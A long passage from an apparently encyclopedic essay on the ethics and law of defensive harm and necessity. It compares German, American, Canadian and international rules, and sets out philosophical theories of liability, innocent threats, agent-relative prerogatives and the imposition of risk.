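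The same distinction governs compensation. The dog's owner can claim damages only if the person who hurt the dog was to blame for the danger. If the coat had been valuable enough to justify ruining the handbag, the handbag's owner could have claimed compensation even if the person who ruined it was not to blame for the danger. Section 904 thus requires owners to tolerate the damage but entitles them to payment, much as moral theorists describe a right that someone has justifiably infringed. The section does not specify who must pay. German courts generally hold the person who did the damage liable, while some scholars would have the person who benefited pay, as McMahan would with the diabetic whose life the stolen insulin saved.

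Both sections concern property and require that the damage be necessary, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The contrast gives good support to the claim that harm to an uninvolved person weighs more. Its support for a stricter necessity test is less direct, because the sections differ in their rules on proportionality. To infer the stricter test, we have to assume that a person choosing between two ways of saving the coat must weigh the harms as those rules do.

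The law also draws the line in a different place from philosophers, who separate people who are liable from people who are not. A neighbour whose dog escapes through no fault of his own has done nothing to forfeit his rights, yet the law protects him less than the stranger with the handbag. German scholars apply a similar intermediate standard, which they call defensive necessity, to people who endanger others without unlawfully attacking them.

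### Passengers on a hijacked aircraft

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt, but he eventually landed. The German parliament responded to this and to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with the Aviation Security Act of 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could prevent this. They first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and divert it, and only the defence minister or a deputy could order them to fire. The Act therefore contained a demanding necessity condition, and shooting down an aircraft might have saved far more people than were on board.

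Six frequent air travellers challenged the Act, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared section 14(3) void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in an emergency of this kind, and that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity. The judges refused to weigh the passengers' lives against the lives of people on the ground. In their view, the state would be treating the passengers as objects, "killed as a means to save others".

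That phrase does not fit the usual philosophical sense of a means. The missile would protect the people on the ground just as well if the hijackers were alone on the aircraft, so the passengers' deaths do nothing to protect them. The passengers are in Workman's position, not that of the healthy patient whose organs would save five others. If the judgment is right, it must rest on a broader principle than the ban on using people. One candidate is that a state may not declare in advance that it may kill some innocent citizens to save others.

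Parts of the judgment fit this reading. The judges objected to a statute that made the killing lawful, but they expressly left open how the criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. Kutz similarly worries about justifying torture in advance.

The judges also rejected several arguments for a lesser-evil exception. They said that the passengers being doomed anyway would not justify shooting them down, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live, and that nobody on the ground could usually be sure they were doomed. They called it a fiction that people who board an aircraft consent to being shot down, and they denied that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means.

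The judges stopped short of absolutism on one point. Some people had argued that citizens must sacrifice their lives if this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The judges did not decide whether such a duty exists, because a hijacking of this kind does not threaten the existence of the state. They also confined their ruling to deployments outside war. A threshold deontologist with a very high threshold could accept all of this.

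The Federal Constitutional Court found no substantive objection to shooting down an aircraft carrying only hijackers, though section 14(3) was void in that case too because the federal government lacked the power to enact it. The judges considered necessity and proportionality separately, finding first that no equally effective method would harm the hijackers less, and then that the harm was proportionate. Hijackers create the need for force and can end it at any time by giving up their plan, which "lowers the weight of the fundamental rights interference". This reasoning is very close to Lazar's idea of morally weighted harm.

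The judges also treated uncertainty differently for the two groups. Associations of pilots and cabin crew had told them that people on the ground would often have to guess what was happening on board. For the passengers, the judges counted this as a further reason against shooting. But they thought the hijackers were responsible for the remaining risk of a mistake, since people who meant no harm could show it by turning away or landing. This supports the suggestion that a defender needs stronger evidence to harm a bystander than to harm an attacker.

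People under the flight path had more protection than the hijackers but less than the passengers. Falling debris might kill them, and they are as innocent as the passengers. But the judges left the minister to consider that danger in each case, and did not treat it as a reason to rule out every attack on an aircraft carrying only hijackers.

### The Model Penal Code

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, is more open to lesser-evil reasoning. Its rule on self-protection, in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, justifies force that a person believes is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against another's unlawful force. He generally need not retreat before using moderate force. He may use deadly force only against threats of death, serious injury, kidnapping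 or rape, and he must first retreat if he knows he can do so in complete safety, though not from his home and usually not from his workplace. Many states have since dropped the duty to retreat.

Section 3.02 contains the necessity defence, known as choice of evils. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a person may commit an offence that he believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the law against that offence is meant to prevent. German law requires the avoided harm to be substantially greater, but section 3.02 does not. The Institute's commentary describes someone who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people in a farmhouse. It treats the killing as justified because the act saves more innocent lives than it takes.

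Taken literally, the rule could justify killing one person to save two. No threshold deontologist discussed so far would set the ratio that low, and the German judges would not have weighed the lives at all. The Code is still stricter about bystanders than about attackers. Under section 3.04, a victim may kill several attackers to save her own life, but section 3.02 does not allow anyone to kill several bystanders to save one person.

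The Code also treats a person's earlier mistakes differently in the two defences. A person who recklessly or negligently creates the need to choose between evils cannot use section 3.02 against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, a state version of the section, contains a similar limit and adds that the harm must be imminent. In self-defence, a person who provokes an attack loses the right to use deadly force only if he provoked it in order to kill or seriously injure someone. Betty, who goes to a party knowing that Albert will attack her there, keeps her right to defend herself against him. If she had to break another guest's leg to survive, a prosecutor could ask whether she was reckless in going. This lends some legal support to the idea that more of a person's earlier options count when the harm falls on a bystander.

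Section 3.09 also covers a defender who endangers an attacker and a bystander with the same act. If she is justified in using force against the attacker but recklessly or negligently injures an innocent person, her justification is no defence to a charge of recklessness or negligence toward that person. The drafters thus required two separate judgements about one act, as McMahan does in the case where Victor throws a grenade at Andy and hits Billy.

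### Canada and the idea of an excuse

Canadian judges make necessity harder to plead than self-defence, mainly because they regard it as a different kind of defence. A *justification* makes an act right, or at least permissible, while an *excuse* leaves the act wrong but spares the person punishment. In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada classed necessity as an excuse for people who have no realistic choice.

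The defendants in *Perka* were smuggling more than 30 tonnes of cannabis by sea from Colombia toward Alaska. They said engine trouble and bad weather had forced them to land on the Canadian coast. The judges sent the case back for a new trial because the trial judge had not properly directed the jury on whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative. They said courts must keep the necessity defence "strictly controlled and scrupulously limited". A Nova Scotia judge later quoted that passage in the case of a man who had driven while impaired to take an injured companion to hospital.

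In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada set out three requirements for the defence of necessity. The accused must face imminent peril, have no reasonable legal alternative, and not inflict harm out of proportion to the harm avoided. Robert Latimer had killed his 12-year-old daughter, who had severe cerebral palsy and was believed to be in great pain, after learning that doctors wanted to operate on her again. The court held that he met none of them. It reasoned that he could have gone on caring for her and relieving her pain as far as possible, or let an institution do so, and that killing her was a far greater harm than the suffering he wanted to prevent.

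The court in *Latimer* left open whether killing someone could ever be proportionate, so the case does not settle what Engineer may do. It is also a poor guide to lesser-evil justifications, because the person Latimer harmed was the person he said he was trying to help.

The Supreme Court of Canada directly addressed innocent third parties in *R. v. Ryan* (2013). Nicole Ryan's husband had repeatedly threatened to kill her and their daughter. She agreed to pay $25,000 to an undercover police officer posing as a hit man to kill him. The trial judge acquitted her on the ground of duress, a defence for people forced by threats to commit crimes. The Supreme Court rejected that ground because her husband had not threatened her to make her commit an offence, but it halted the proceedings so that she would not face another trial.

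To explain why duress could not fill gaps in the law of self-defence, the judges compared the people harmed in each kind of case. An attacker is responsible for the situation in which someone uses force against him, whereas the victim in duress and necessity is "generally an innocent third party". They concluded that self-defence should be more readily available than the other two defences. Unlike a person pleading duress or necessity, a defender does not have to show that she had "no other legal way out".

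This is one of the clearest judicial statements that the law gives uninvolved people more protection, but its value as evidence is limited. The word "generally" means the judges are describing the typical case, and they do not list the victim's innocence among the elements of duress. Ryan's intended victim was her abuser, so the court was not deciding how much harm a bystander has to bear. In *Perka*, the strict rule on alternatives applied to smugglers who had not injured any bystander to escape the storm, which suggests that the rule has another source.

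Critics have also doubted the underlying classification. *Necessity as a Justification*, a critique of *Perka*, warns that treating necessity only as an excuse will encourage arguments based on fiction. If a passer-by breaks a window to save a child, it seems odd to say that she did wrong but is excused because she could not help it. An editorial in the *Criminal Law Quarterly*, *The Duress Mess* (2013), complained that *Ryan* made a confused area of law worse. The line between self-defence and necessity has since blurred. Parliament had replaced the old rules on self-defence with a broad reasonableness test, under which the availability of other responses is one factor among several. In *R. v. Khill* (2021), the Supreme Court accepted that self-defence under the new test may sometimes be closer to an excuse.

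### Soldiers and civilians

The law of war weighs lives most unequally. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires commanders who can choose between several military targets offering a similar advantage to attack the one likely to cause the least danger to civilian lives and property. Suppose that destroying either of two bridges would delay the enemy equally. Fifty soldiers guard the first, and one civilian lives beside the second, which is unguarded. If attacking the second bridge would endanger the civilian, the commander must attack the first, because the rule does not count the soldiers' lives in the comparison.

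But the rule is narrower than Lazar's or McMahan's necessity condition. It applies only when the advantages are similar, so it does not require a commander to give up a significant advantage to spare a civilian. Other parts of Article 57 go further, requiring commanders to take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians and forbidding attacks if that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. People can still disagree about what is "feasible", and so about how much extra risk soldiers must accept, just as Frowe disagrees with Firth and Quong about how much a person must bear.

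The Protocol's rules also do not depend on who is liable. They treat soldiers on both sides alike, whether or not their cause is just. McMahan thinks soldiers fighting a just war have usually done nothing to become liable to attack, so on his view Article 57 gives no weight in this comparison to the lives of many people who still have a right not to be killed.

### From law to morality

Lawmakers in different traditions have distinguished aggressors from uninvolved people, sometimes in disputes as minor as damage to a neighbour's property. Their agreement is evidence that the distinction reflects something people care about, and not only intuitions about trolley cases. It is much weaker evidence of how large the difference should be. The drafters of the Model Penal Code would count lives in the dike case, while German judges refused to do so in the aircraft case. They cannot both have described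 what morality permits, unless the difference between a private person and the state explains the conflict.

A rule can also be good for courts to apply even if it doesn't match what each person ought to do. Legislators have to consider how people will behave when frightened, what a jury can find out afterwards, and who might abuse a permission. The German judges could have been right to strike down the Act even if, in some terrible case, a minister would be right to give the order. A court that excuses Engineer keeps her out of prison without deciding whether Workman had to accept his death.

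German law usually allows a victim to stand her ground rather than retreat, though almost everyone in the philosophical debate thinks she ought to leave if she can do so safely. German scholars defend the legal rule partly as a way of upholding the legal order against wrongdoers. That reason concerns the public as well as the attacker and his victim, and the text of section 32 does not mention it. *What U.S. Law Reformers Can Learn from Germany's Value-Explicit Approach to Self-Defense* notes that German commentators discuss such values at length, while leading American and English textbooks rarely do. Without that discussion, a reader could easily assume that the rule exists because an attacker's life counts for little, and miss that it is meant partly to protect the legal order.

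Legal categories are therefore most useful to moral theory as a source of cases. The law protects the dog owner, the attacking child and the conscripted soldier less than it protects a bystander, even though all three may be blameless.

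## People who are neither culpable attackers nor bystanders

An attacking child or a conscripted soldier can threaten someone's life without being to blame for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such people have a bystander's protection, less than that, or no more than a murderer has. They usually test their theories on three cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes together:

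- In Conscientious Driver, Driver maintains her car well and always drives carefully. Through no fault of hers, she loses control of it. It will kill Victim unless he blows it up with a grenade, which will kill Driver.
- In Mistake, Resident takes a murderer's innocent twin for the murderer and is about to shoot him. This is the case in which Frowe thinks the twin should jump off the porch if he can.
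- In Ray Gun, which comes from Nozick, the wind blows Falling Person down a well. She will crush Victim, who is stuck at the bottom, and survive the fall, unless he vaporises her with a ray gun.

Many people think that Victim and the twin may kill if they have no other way to survive. This is hard to explain, because none of the three threateners is culpable, and killing one person to save another is not the lesser evil.

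### Four accounts of liability

All four main accounts concern *unjust threats*, which are threats to people who are not liable to them. They differ about what else makes a person liable.

| Account | What makes a person liable | Driver | Resident | Falling Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Being to blame for an unjust threat | No | No | No |
| Causal | Being about to violate someone's right, even without acting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
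| Responsibility | Being morally responsible for an unjust threat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moral status | Being responsible for treating someone as if he lacked a right he has | No | Yes | No |

Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account. Driver and Resident do nothing wrong given their evidence, and Falling Person does nothing at all, so on this account all three keep their right not to be killed. Many people find this too restrictive.

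Thomson, who developed the causal account, reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that Falling Person has no right to kill Victim, so Falling Person has a duty not to kill him and will breach it by landing on him, even though she cannot help it. McMahan, Otsuka and others object that a falling stone has no right to kill anyone either, yet stones do not violate rights. Thomson could answer that only moral agents have duties, and that they can breach them without doing anything, as when someone breaks a promise to attend a lunch by forgetting about it.

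People who are merely in the way create a more serious difficulty for Thomson. Someone who maliciously blocks Victim's escape from a fire is surely liable to be harmed. If a person's agency makes no difference to liability, someone who blocks his escape innocently must be liable too, but Thomson denies that Victim may harm the innocent blocker.

McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend the responsibility account. Otsuka suggests that a threatener is responsible if she is of sound mind, controls her actions and knows that they are dangerous. Driver knows that even careful driving can kill, and Resident knows that she is aiming a gun at someone. Each gambles with another person's life, so if the gamble goes badly, it is fairer for the harm to fall on her than on her victim. Falling Person has not gambled, and Otsuka thinks she is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, so Victim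 may not kill her.

This account depends heavily on how likely a harm seemed beforehand. Suppose a terrorist has secretly rigged Caller's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb and kill Victim. McMahan thinks Caller is not liable because he has no reason to suspect this. But given Caller's evidence, a rigged phone is still possible, though much less likely than a fatal skid. It seems odd that a small difference between two tiny probabilities could decide whether a person keeps the right to life.

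Lazar also asks why a coin toss shouldn't decide who lives, since Victim chose to walk beside a road knowing that cars sometimes go out of control. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers by moving the accident to a poor village where cars rarely appear. Each villager has a minute chance of being hit, but Driver passes many villagers and so has a much greater chance of hitting one of them, which means that only she has taken a significant risk. This is a good answer for the village, but Lazar's objection may still apply on a busy street.

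Ferzan argues that Resident would also be gambling if she did not shoot, since she might lose her own life. Bazargan replies that Resident may gamble with her own life, but that shooting shifts the risk to someone who may be innocent. This reply is harder to make if Resident reasonably believes that the man at the door will murder her child. Parents plausibly have a duty to defend their children, so Resident would lose her rights by doing what her evidence required.

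Bazargan also replies more generally to the complaint that holding careful people liable is unfair. Suppose an injured walker breaks into a remote cabin for bandages. He acts permissibly but still has to pay for the damage, so acting permissibly does not rule out every kind of liability. Someone might accept this but deny that anyone who acts permissibly can be liable to attack. Bazargan answers that the cabin's owner may not use force to keep the walker out, because this would prevent the walker from saving a life. Letting Driver's car hit Victim would not save anyone except Driver herself.

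On Quong's moral status account, Resident is liable but Driver is not. Resident's evidence makes it permissible to shoot only on the assumption that the man at the door has no right not to be killed, and the twin does have that right. Quong thinks Driver makes no such assumption about Victim, because the benefits of careful driving limit our rights against its risks. David Clark objected in 2026 that this account excludes too many people from liability. A man who fires a gun in the mistaken belief that nobody is in range makes no assumption about anyone's rights, but he may still seem liable when he endangers someone. A person who wrongly believes she has a lesser-evil justification may also seem liable, even though such a justification assumes that the person she will harm has a right not to be harmed.

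### What liability changes about necessity

Suppose Driver's car is about to hit ten people. A rescuer can blow it up, which will kill Driver but is certain to save the ten. Or she can lay a spike strip, which will not hurt anyone but has only an 80 percent chance of stopping the car. On average, blowing up the car saves two more of the ten.

If Driver is liable, her death might count half as much as the death of one of the ten, so preventing two deaths would easily justify killing her. If she is not liable, her death might count five times as much as one of theirs, as a bystander's did in the earlier example. Blowing up the car would then be unnecessary, and the rescuer would have to use the spike strip. These figures are only illustrative, but people who agree about all the facts and about how to test necessity can still disagree about what is necessary if they hold different theories of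 liability.

If the strip had only a 40 percent chance of working, blowing up the car would save six more people on average. That would justify killing Driver even if she were not liable. But if only Victim is in danger, he has no lesser-evil justification for killing her at these weights, even when he has no alternative. Anyone who thinks that Driver is not liable but that Victim may kill her needs another justification.

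### Liability for part of a harm

So far, each account has treated a person as either liable to be killed or not liable. Bazargan calls this the *Simple Account* and attributes it to Otsuka. On that view, anyone with enough responsibility to be liable for a lethal threat is liable to be killed if nothing less will stop her. He calls his own view, which scales liability to responsibility, the *Complex Account*. He thinks Resident is liable to more harm than Driver because she means to kill, which is a much greater moral risk than driving.

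Bazargan thinks neither Driver nor Resident is responsible enough to be liable to be killed, but he would allow their victims to kill them if the victims had no other way to save themselves. He relies on a *combined justification*, in which the person's liability justifies part of the harm and the rest is justified as the lesser evil. He argues that it is better to kill someone who is liable to substantial harm than to let her kill someone who is liable to none.

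Suppose that a death counts as 100 units of harm and that Resident is 40 percent responsible for threatening the twin's life. On the simple rule from Bazargan's earlier article, she is liable to 40 units of harm. If the twin kills her, the other 60 units need a lesser-evil justification. Killing her prevents 100 units of harm to him, which is more than the 60 that need to be justified.

However, it may not be great enough. Suppose a lesser-evil justification requires preventing five times as much harm as one inflicts. To save his own life, the twin could then inflict only 20 units beyond what Resident is liable to, so he could kill her only if she were at least 80 percent responsible. This is a serious problem for an account of *minimally* responsible threateners. Bazargan could reply that the ratio is lower when the person harmed poses the threat and is already liable to some harm. German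 law applies a similarly lenient standard to the owner of a dangerous dog. But he would need to defend the lower ratio separately, because adding liability to the usual lesser-evil justification does not produce it.

Even if each unit of harm beyond Resident's liability counts only once, necessity protects her more than it protects a culpable attacker. Suppose the twin can either kill her, which is certain to save his life, or wound her, which inflicts 40 units of harm and has a 70 percent chance of saving him. Killing her inflicts another 60 units, all beyond her liability, to prevent an average of 30 more, so he may only wound her. A fully culpable attacker would be liable to those 60 units as well. If they therefore counted for only a tenth as much, they would amount to six, less than the extra 30 prevented, and the twin could kill the attacker.

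Combined justifications could also limit how many partly responsible attackers a defender may kill. If a death counts as 100 units of harm, killing an attacker who is 40 percent responsible leaves 60 units that the defender must justify as the lesser evil. To kill two such attackers to save one person, the defender would therefore have to justify inflicting 120 units of harm to prevent 100. Killing fully culpable attackers leaves no harm to justify this way, so their number would make no difference. Bazargan has used this approach to address the puzzle about multiple attackers, though Steinhoff is sceptical of combined justifications.

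Quong denies that liability varies with blame in this way. Suppose Dave and Eric each threaten someone with an equally violent mugging, Dave with no excuse and Eric under mild pressure from others. Quong finds it counterintuitive that some amount of defensive force would be proportionate against Dave but not against Eric. He says the same about two men who threaten equally violent assaults in a bar, one sober and the other mildly drunk because his friends secretly gave him alcohol. In his view, how much harm people are liable to depends on the importance of the right they threaten.

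Quong's examples are less damaging to Bazargan than they may seem. The excuses in them are slight, so Bazargan's view implies only a small difference between Dave and Eric, which our intuitions may not be precise enough to detect. Resident, who is not to blame at all, is a better test. Quong thinks she is liable to as much force as a murderer. If, as Frowe thinks, the twin must accept a broken leg to avoid killing her but not to avoid killing a murderer, her innocence must affect at least what he owes her. That favours a scale, though the scale may concern how much defenders must give up rather than how much harm attackers are liable to.

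### Whether the standard itself depends on culpability

Steinhoff and Jonas Haeg propose making the necessity standard itself depend on whether the threatener is culpable. Either proposal could be right even if a given injury counted equally for every liable person.

Steinhoff appeals to a principle of reciprocity, on which an attacker who uses unnecessary violence is in no position to complain when it is used against him. He therefore thinks that culpable aggressors, unlike innocent ones, forfeit rights against proportionate but unnecessary defence. In *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, he extends this to some non-defensive harm. The twin would wrong Resident if he killed her when he could safely step aside, but he would not wrong a real murderer by doing the same.

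For Steinhoff, killing the murderer would still be unjustified because, as with the oak, the lack of a right does not by itself justify anything. He thinks the necessity condition exists to protect innocent people from defenders who might harm them by mistake. He calls it a requirement of fair precaution, which balances an innocent defender's interests against those of other innocent people.

Steinhoff's necessity condition is harsh on the attacker because its purpose is not to protect him. Steinhoff follows the German courts in not requiring literally the least harmful defence. He also doesn't require that a defence have any chance of success, so a woman may bite and scratch a rapist even if she knows that this will not stop him. Steinhoff's explanation of the condition as a precaution is most convincing when a defender cannot be sure who is attacking or why. It is less clear why precaution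 should protect an attacker whom the defender knows to be culpable, if nobody else is at risk.

Haeg's proposal concerns what defenders do before an attack. In Damage, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Villain is culpably trying to kill Victim, who has a Taser and a gun. Victim destroys the Taser and can then save himself only by shooting Villain dead. Killing Villain is now the least harmful way to stop him, but only because Victim destroyed the Taser.

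Daniel Schwartz argues in *Necessity Historically Considered* (2020) that a defence can be excessive even if nothing milder would work at the time of the attack. He thinks the requirement to choose the least harmful means applies as soon as there is a solid presumption that an attack will come, which may be long before it starts. Victim might therefore violate necessity if he deliberately leaves his Taser at home and can then save himself only by killing Villain. Schwartz distinguishes *wanton* harm, which achieves nothing valuable, from *excessive* harm, which is unnecessary but does achieve something valuable. He thinks excessive harm is generally less bad, so killing Villain may still be the lesser evil, and he does not conclude that Victim must let Villain kill him.

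Haeg's 2025 article *Necessity Over Time*, as the encyclopedia summarises it, rejects this distinction. Third parties have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. Victim could also kill several villains who attacked him together after he had destroyed his Taser, though killing several people to save one is not the lesser evil. Haeg suggests that two standards apply instead:

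- *Ahistorical necessity* considers only the options the defender has now, and applies to defence against culpable threateners.
- *Historical necessity* also considers options the defender gave up earlier, and applies to defence against non-culpable threateners.

Suppose the twin knows that people in the area will mistake him for his brother, and deliberately leaves his Taser at home and brings a gun instead. When Resident attacks, he can survive only by shooting her dead. On Haeg's view, his earlier choice counts against killing her, but would not count against killing a culpable attacker in the same position. Killing Resident could still be justified, because failing the historical test only makes a killing harder to justify. Presumably, the choice would also matter less if carrying the Taser had been a serious burden.

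Fabre similarly concludes that Betty wrongs a mistaken Albert if she goes to the party knowing that he will attack her there. Fabre argues that we owe it to one another not to expose people to the risk of doing something terrible. If Albert killed Betty and survived, he would be known as a killer and might suffer lifelong remorse. Fabre is also inclined to think that Betty must accept a greater burden to spare Albert if he is mistaken than if he is culpable.

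If these views are right, no single line separates attackers from bystanders. Resident's injuries may weigh less than a bystander's because she is responsible for the threat, but she may have as much right as a bystander to complain about unnecessary harm or about options that the defender gave up. Falling Person has the same complaints on Steinhoff's and Haeg's views, and if Otsuka is right, her injuries also weigh as much as a bystander's.

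### Giving one's own life more weight

Falling Person is the hardest of the three cases to justify by either liability or the lesser evil. Unless the causal account is right, Victim needs some other justification for killing her. Quong thinks Victim has the same *agent-relative prerogative* to favour his own life that Workman has against Engineer. Philosophers first used this idea to explain why people need not make large sacrifices to help strangers. Kagan objected that if people may favour themselves when deciding whether to help, it is hard to see why they may not also do so when deciding whether to harm. Quong and others accept that conclusion and use it to explain self-defence against innocent threats.

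Suppose that killing a person who is not liable counts five times as much as letting someone die, and that Victim may give his own life six times the weight of another person's. He may then kill Falling Person to save himself. She may also give her own life extra weight, so she would be permitted to defend herself against him if she could shoot first.

Even if Victim has this prerogative, he faces a demanding necessity test. If he could cut his risk of death to 50 percent by curling up in a corner of the well, he would have to do so, because the risk that killing Falling Person would remove counts for three and killing her counts for five. With these weights, he may kill her only if the alternative leaves him with at least a five in six chance of dying.

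The main objection to such prerogatives is that they permit too much. If Victim may give his own life enough weight to kill Falling Person, he may also turn a trolley away from himself and toward Workman, who threatens nobody. The same reasoning seems to let a starving man eat a baby, or let someone fleeing a fire trample to death an innocent person who is in the way. Quong excludes some of these cases because he forbids people to save themselves by using what belongs to others. But he seems willing to allow the trolley case, since he thinks the bodyguard in his example might have been permitted to turn the trolley toward the client if they had no contract. Fabre, following a comment by Frowe, calls this assumption controversial. A prerogative strong enough to explain Ray Gun therefore seems to reduce the protection of real bystanders, unless something other than the weight of Victim's own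 life separates the cases.

Lazar uses special relationships in a different way. He thinks that duties to people close to us can change what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them. McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, sets out the argument, in which nobody is liable to any harm:

1. You may redirect a meteor away from five people even though this will kill one bystander.
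2. You may save one person who is close to you instead of saving five strangers.
3. So you may redirect a meteor away from one person who is close to you even though this will kill one bystander.

If saving the five is important enough to justify killing the bystander, and saving your child is at least as important as saving the five, then saving your child seems important enough to justify killing the bystander too. McMahan doubts that this argument is valid. Whether an act is permissible can depend on the alternatives, and a choice that involves killing may raise considerations that do not arise when someone only chooses whom to save. The values may also be too imprecise to compare in this way.

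He also thinks that even if the argument were valid, it would apply only to redirecting an existing threat. Foot contrasted the trolley case with one in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another patient. Few people think the doctors may do this. Similarly, McMahan thinks a parent may not save her child from the meteor by setting off an explosion that will kill a bystander. He allows that a parent might be permitted to kill a bystander as a side effect of saving her child, even if the child could not do the same to save himself. But he does not think this permission extends to saving a neighbour.

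A stranger cannot appeal to prerogatives or special ties to justify intervening. Suppose a passer-by at the top of the well has the ray gun and no connection to either person. If Falling Person is not liable, the passer-by may not kill her to save Victim alone, even if Victim would have been permitted to kill her himself. The passer-by would need a lesser-evil justification, just as for killing a bystander.

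## Risks imposed on many people, some of whom may gain

Engineer knows that turning the trolley will kill Workman, but people who endanger others usually know only that they might hurt someone. A factory's fumes may kill some of its neighbours, and a driver has a tiny chance of hitting each pedestrian she passes. A lesser-evil justification justifies infringing a right, so it matters whether imposing a risk infringes a right even if the harm never happens.

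### Whether people have a right against risk

Suppose Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Rowe uses this case in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* to distinguish whether Beth wrongs Adam, which she does on several plausible accounts, from whether she harms him. Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani think that imposing a risk can itself be a harm. If they are right, someone who exposes a million people to a risk may harm all of them even if nobody falls ill.

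At the other extreme, people might have a right only against the harm itself. Adam would then have no complaint, because Beth missed him. That seems too lenient on Beth, and it gives little guidance to people deciding whether to drive, since they do not know whether they will hit somebody. This view can also be too harsh. In a case that Quong discusses, a man flips a light switch and unknowingly sets off an explosion that badly burns his neighbour. Quong denies that the neighbour had a right that he leave the switch alone. Some writers therefore distinguish rights that a person can breach without any way of knowing it from rights that require only reasonable precautions.

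A full-strength right against every risk would forbid almost everything people do. One solution is to make the right weaker as the risk shrinks. David McCarthy's risk–liability theory applies a similar idea to compensation. On the usual view, tort law makes people repair the wrongful losses they cause, whereas McCarthy would make them liable for imposing the risk. In a simple version, someone who imposes a 1 percent risk of a 100,000-euro loss owes 1,000 euros whether or not the loss occurs. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends the theory against objections that Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein raised to similar ideas.

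Another solution is that people have a right only against unreasonable risks. But a risk is often unreasonable because the person imposing it could have achieved the same thing more safely. On this view, necessity helps determine whether people have a right against a risk, as well as whether someone may override that right.

### Careful driving

Quong thinks that careful drivers infringe no right by endangering pedestrians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the practice of careful driving does enough good to justify its risks, and that this shapes people's rights, so that nobody has a right that others refrain from it. He relies on three features of the practice: its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups, the harm is incidental, and everyone benefits. Even people without cars ride in buses, receive deliveries and live in an economy that depends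 on roads. If Quong is right, a driver needs no lesser-evil justification for the risk she imposes, however trivial her journey. (This is also why he denies that Driver is liable in Conscientious Driver.)

Frowe objects that Quong considers the risk of the particular journey but the benefits of everyone's driving. He considers the particular journey's risk because driving on a dangerously icy road is not careful, however safe driving usually is. Frowe thinks a journey can be justified only by the good it might do itself. Suppose that Driver is going to the cinema and has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. Rider goes out on her horse for an equally enjoyable afternoon and imposes the same risk. Frowe sees no moral difference between them, although riding does much less for the economy. And a man who drives carefully to the place where he plans to murder his wife cannot justify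 endangering pedestrians by appealing to the good that bus drivers do.

Quong could reply that people have to live by general rules, because nobody can check the purpose of every journey. Frowe answers that unjustified risks do not become justified because they are hard to prevent, which seems right about the would-be murderer. But her own view also relies on the benefits of a general permission. She thinks people may take some risks for their own sake partly because they could not otherwise live autonomous lives. In return, they must be willing to bear the losses if things go wrong. Pedestrian has no right that Driver stay at home, but she keeps her right that Driver not kill her. Similarly, if Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his own and his car is about to hit Alice's fence, she may damage the car to stop it. If she can't stop it, he should pay for the fence.

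Quong objects that many victims can neither defend themselves nor obtain compensation. If only 40 percent of victims could obtain compensation, the condition would seem to prohibit the activity in the other 60 percent of cases. Frowe replies that an activity can be permissible if enough potential victims can use one remedy or the other. This reply works well for damage to fences but less well for deaths, since nobody can compensate the dead. It hardly works at all for a risk of killing everyone who could have claimed compensation.

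On both views, it matters how risks are distributed. In his book on risk, Oberdiek favours describing a risk in the gravest terms that apply to it. His reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds this too restrictive when people impose risks on one another and share the benefits widely. But the reviewer allows that Oberdiek may have a stronger case when the person at risk is a pedestrian who never drives.

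### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if the agent could justify it to each person it affects. They therefore compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. When an act is risky, they can judge a complaint *ex ante*, by the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by what the person actually suffers. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) developed an ex ante version, in which the strength of a person's claim depends on the policy's expected benefit or harm to her.

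A case much like one of Frick's shows the difference. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first will save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of recovering completely and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. If the small risk of death is better for each child than a certain limp, nobody has an ex ante complaint against the second vaccine. But about 1,000 children will die, and ex post each of them has a stronger complaint than any child with a limp would have had.

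One difficulty for the ex ante view is that a complaint can depend on what people know. Suppose that the second vaccine fails only in children with a particular gene. Before anyone tests for it, each child has a 0.1 percent risk. Once doctors know who has the gene, 1,000 children face certain death and have overwhelming complaints. It seems odd that the doctors could make the second vaccine permissible by not testing. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of the risk on the available evidence. Children with the gene would then have the full complaint even before the test. Each child would have only a small complaint if the outcome depended on a truly random process.

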